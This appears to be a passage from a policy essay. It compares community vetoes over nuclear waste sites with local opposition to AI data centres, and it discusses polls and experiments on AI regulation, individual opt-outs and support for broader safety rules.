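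Directed siting had 46% support and 27% opposition, while volunteer siting had 52% support and 21% opposition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.31 and 4.57, so consent helped by only about a quarter of a point. Volunteering is also closer to a collective opt-in than to a veto. And since few respondents would ever live beside a repository, the result is better evidence of what the general public considers fair than of what a host town would accept.

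In the same study, 45% of respondents supported giving state governors a final veto, 40% supported a veto that Congress could override, and 39% supported a purely advisory role. These answers show which power people preferred governors to have, but not whether it would make people more willing to take the waste.

Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2013), in *Public Preferences Related to Consent-Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities*, asked 2,017 adults more detailed questions. Most thought governors should be able to veto a community's consent, and so should citizens voting in a referendum. Most would let a community withdraw until the developer submitted a licence application, but not after regulators had issued the licence. Withdrawal after licensing could waste years of work and a lot of public money.

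That report also analysed 269 attempts to build nuclear facilities around the world, mostly reactors. Federal countries, where power is less centralised, had less open opposition to proposed facilities, all else being equal. They were also less likely to complete the facilities, so local power may reduce protest partly by stopping projects before anyone needs to protest. Public hearings and similar ways of involving people had no measurable effect on whether a facility got built. But developers tended to add them where opposition already existed, and a hearing is a much weaker right than a veto.

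### What communities did with the right

Finland gives the host municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept one, and the waste company has since built it. Sweden's first attempts to find a site failed when voters in Storuman and Malå rejected further studies in the 1990s. The Swedish waste company left both places and turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. One of them, Östhammar, approved a repository in 2020.

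The Swedish veto let Storuman and Malå drop out, so the company could look for somewhere more willing, but it did not win them over. Eurajoki and Östhammar knew the industry and depended on it for jobs, which may explain their consent better than the veto does. But familiarity isn't essential. In 2024 the Canadian town of Ignace, which has no nuclear plant, and the nearby Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to go ahead with a repository project.

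A community veto also requires deciding who counts as the community. In 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria, England, wanted to continue the search for a site, but the county council voted against it and the process ended. A veto held by a wider area lets people far from the site block a project that its neighbours want, while a veto held by a single village leaves the next village with no say.

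Nevada shows what can happen when a veto isn't secure. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository. Nevada's governor vetoed the choice in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto within months. The state kept fighting, and in 2010 the federal government asked to withdraw its licence application. Switzerland's national parliament went further and abolished the cantons' power to block a repository, after voters in the canton of Nidwalden had rejected plans for one in 1995 and 2002.

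### Data centres: many places say no

The most visible local dispute over AI is now about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them in the United States, and a larger share opposed building them in their own communities. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a Heatmap survey in which 75% opposed a data centre nearby.

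People who oppose data centres mostly object to the buildings rather than to AI. In a Fox News poll that Alexander also describes, opponents mentioned energy and water most often, and dislike of AI far less often. *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reports similar concerns in Georgia, which had more data centre space under construction than any other state. There, 61% of likely voters opposed building more, including 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. An individual right to refuse AI would not stop a data centre from drawing on the local water supply, but a town can refuse to have one built.

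Many towns and counties have paused new data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and several Georgia counties paused applications the same year. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the second quarter of that year.

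Local control therefore hasn't stopped the conflict from spreading. One town's success may encourage the next, and campaigners can copy each other's methods. But companies were also proposing far more data centres, and electricity was getting more expensive, so opposition could have spread even if no town had been able to refuse a data centre. Comparing opinion in towns that won a moratorium with opinion in similar towns that lost would help separate these causes, which national polls can't do.

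Even a successful local ban doesn't address some objections. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, buys generating capacity for the whole region. When data centres raise the price of that capacity, households pay more even in a town that refused a data centre. People who oppose data centres everywhere also gain little if the developer builds in the next county.

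### Where do refused projects go?

Critics of local vetoes say that vetoes just move the burden elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre that residents feared would use too much water. The developer went ahead on the same site, outside the city limits, with a design that used less water and took power from the same regional utility. Tucson had lost its chance to attach conditions in return for annexation, though its refusal may have prompted the change in design.

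The same thing can happen across a national border. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Johor, just over the border in Malaysia, became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in the region. By late 2024 Johor was also turning down applications, partly to protect its water and electricity supplies.

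Shifting the burden is worst when the only places left are too poor or too badly organised to refuse. *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), by the sociologist Robert Bullard, makes this argument about landfills and incinerators, which ended up in Black communities in the American South while better-connected neighbourhoods kept them out. Suppose ten data centres could go in any of 50 counties, and 45 refuse. The other five then get an average of two each. If those five had no real power to refuse, the vetoes have made the distribution less fair.

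Willing hosts can also gain from being few, because if only five counties are left, each can demand more tax revenue, quieter cooling or a contribution to the grid. Whether concentration is unjust therefore depends on whether those counties could also have said no. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found in their 2013 report that support for a nuclear waste site rose when it came with a research laboratory, and more modestly when it came with large payments. Communities might likewise respond better to a lasting local benefit than to a payment.

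State rules can address some objections without giving anyone a veto. Alexander quotes the governor of Texas saying that data centres must protect the grid, conserve water and "pay their own way". If a company covers the full cost of its power supply, households benefit even where no town has refused a data centre.

### What people want from AI governance

A seven-country experiment suggests that people care more about the purpose of AI rules than about who makes them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants chose between paired proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on government or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level.

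Putting safety first raised the probability that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. When only one of two proposals put safety first, people chose it about 62% of the time. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, and they varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety appeared in every country except China, where the effect was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

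Participants also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so people who preferred government rules were not rejecting everything else. None of the proposals included an individual right to refuse, so the experiment can't show how people would trade that right against safety rules. But support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, regardless of whether people were on the political left or right, which makes it hard to argue that people mainly want to be left alone.

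### Could personal choice weaken support for general rules?

If people feel they can protect themselves, they may see less need for laws that protect everyone. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on two ways of cutting emissions, a carbon tax and a nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. This one would automatically enrol households in a renewable energy plan, which they could leave.

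People were less likely to support the carbon tax when the nudge was also available, even though a government could adopt both. This was true of people involved in policymaking in one of the experiments. The researchers thought support fell because the nudge gave false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax, support for the tax no longer fell, and the nudge stayed popular.

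Both climate policies aimed to cut emissions, so people could reasonably see the nudge as a substitute for the other policy. The nudge resembles an AI opt-out because it was a default that people could opt out of, but offering job applicants a human assessor and safety-testing powerful AI models address different dangers. The AI opt-out would reduce support for safety testing only if voters confused the two or lost interest in AI once they had the opt-out.

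Later work suggests that attention can shift in this way. *Costly Distractions* (2023), by Hagmann, Loewenstein and two colleagues, describes two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Participants who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour were more likely to propose such policies themselves, and to hold individuals responsible for the problem, than those who read about taxes and mandates. Seth Werfel had found a related effect in Japan in 2017, when people he asked to list their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a higher carbon tax.

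By contrast, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. None of these studies is about AI. Researchers could test the idea for AI simply by telling a random half of respondents that they have a guaranteed right to refuse AI decisions, then asking everyone whether the government should require safety tests. They could also tell a third group about the right but add that it does nothing to prevent accidents or job losses. If Hagmann and colleagues are right, that warning should remove most of any drop in support for requiring safety tests.

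### When an opt-out leads to stronger rules

Defenders of opt-outs argue that rights to refuse and general rules reinforce each other. An agency has to define the right, inspect companies and punish those that ignore it, and it can then take on broader regulation. People who use the right also learn what it fails to cover and have a reason to defend it.

In June 2003, the US government opened the Do Not Call registry, which let people opt out of calls from most telemarketers. About 50 million numbers were on it by September, when a judge ruled that the agency in charge lacked the authority to run it. Two days later, both houses of Congress voted overwhelmingly to supply that authority, because few politicians wanted to tell so many households that the calls would continue.

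California followed a similar path more slowly. A 2018 law let residents stop companies from selling their data. In 2020 voters approved a stronger law, which also created the privacy agency that later wrote the state's opt-out rules for automated decisions. Neither case proves that an opt-out caused the regulation that followed, because the same public anger could have produced both. But they are evidence that a right to refuse doesn't necessarily leave people satisfied and passive.

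The effect of an opt-out may depend on whether it accompanies a law or replaces one. In 2010, US advertising groups launched AdChoices, an icon that leads people to a page where they can opt out of ads based on their browsing. The industry presented such self-regulation as an alternative to new privacy laws. AI companies have made similar offers. In May 2024, while writers and newspapers were suing OpenAI, the company announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say whether their work could be used in training. OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025 but missed that deadline.

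### Choice in the politics of 2026

Individual opt-outs do little to keep AI under human control or to protect workers. In an AP-NORC poll in September, before the US midterm elections, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make each of these goals a high priority, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The poll also found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, thought AI was developing too fast, and that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

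Some industry leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. In late September, he and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which, in Trump's words, the companies would "self-police". The accord relies on self-regulation rather than user choice, but it has the same weakness as a voluntary opt-out because the companies can decide what it requires. Donastorg reports that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

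Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. An individual opt-out would not address these demands, which are about what companies may build.

Data centres gave voters a more concrete choice. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on building them. In Georgia's race for governor, the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause, while the Republican, Rick Jackson, wanted safeguards and said communities should decide. A statewide pause would stop developers from moving to the next county, but it would overrule any town that wanted the tax revenue. Under Jackson's approach, such a town could approve a data centre even if it affected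 its neighbours' power and water.
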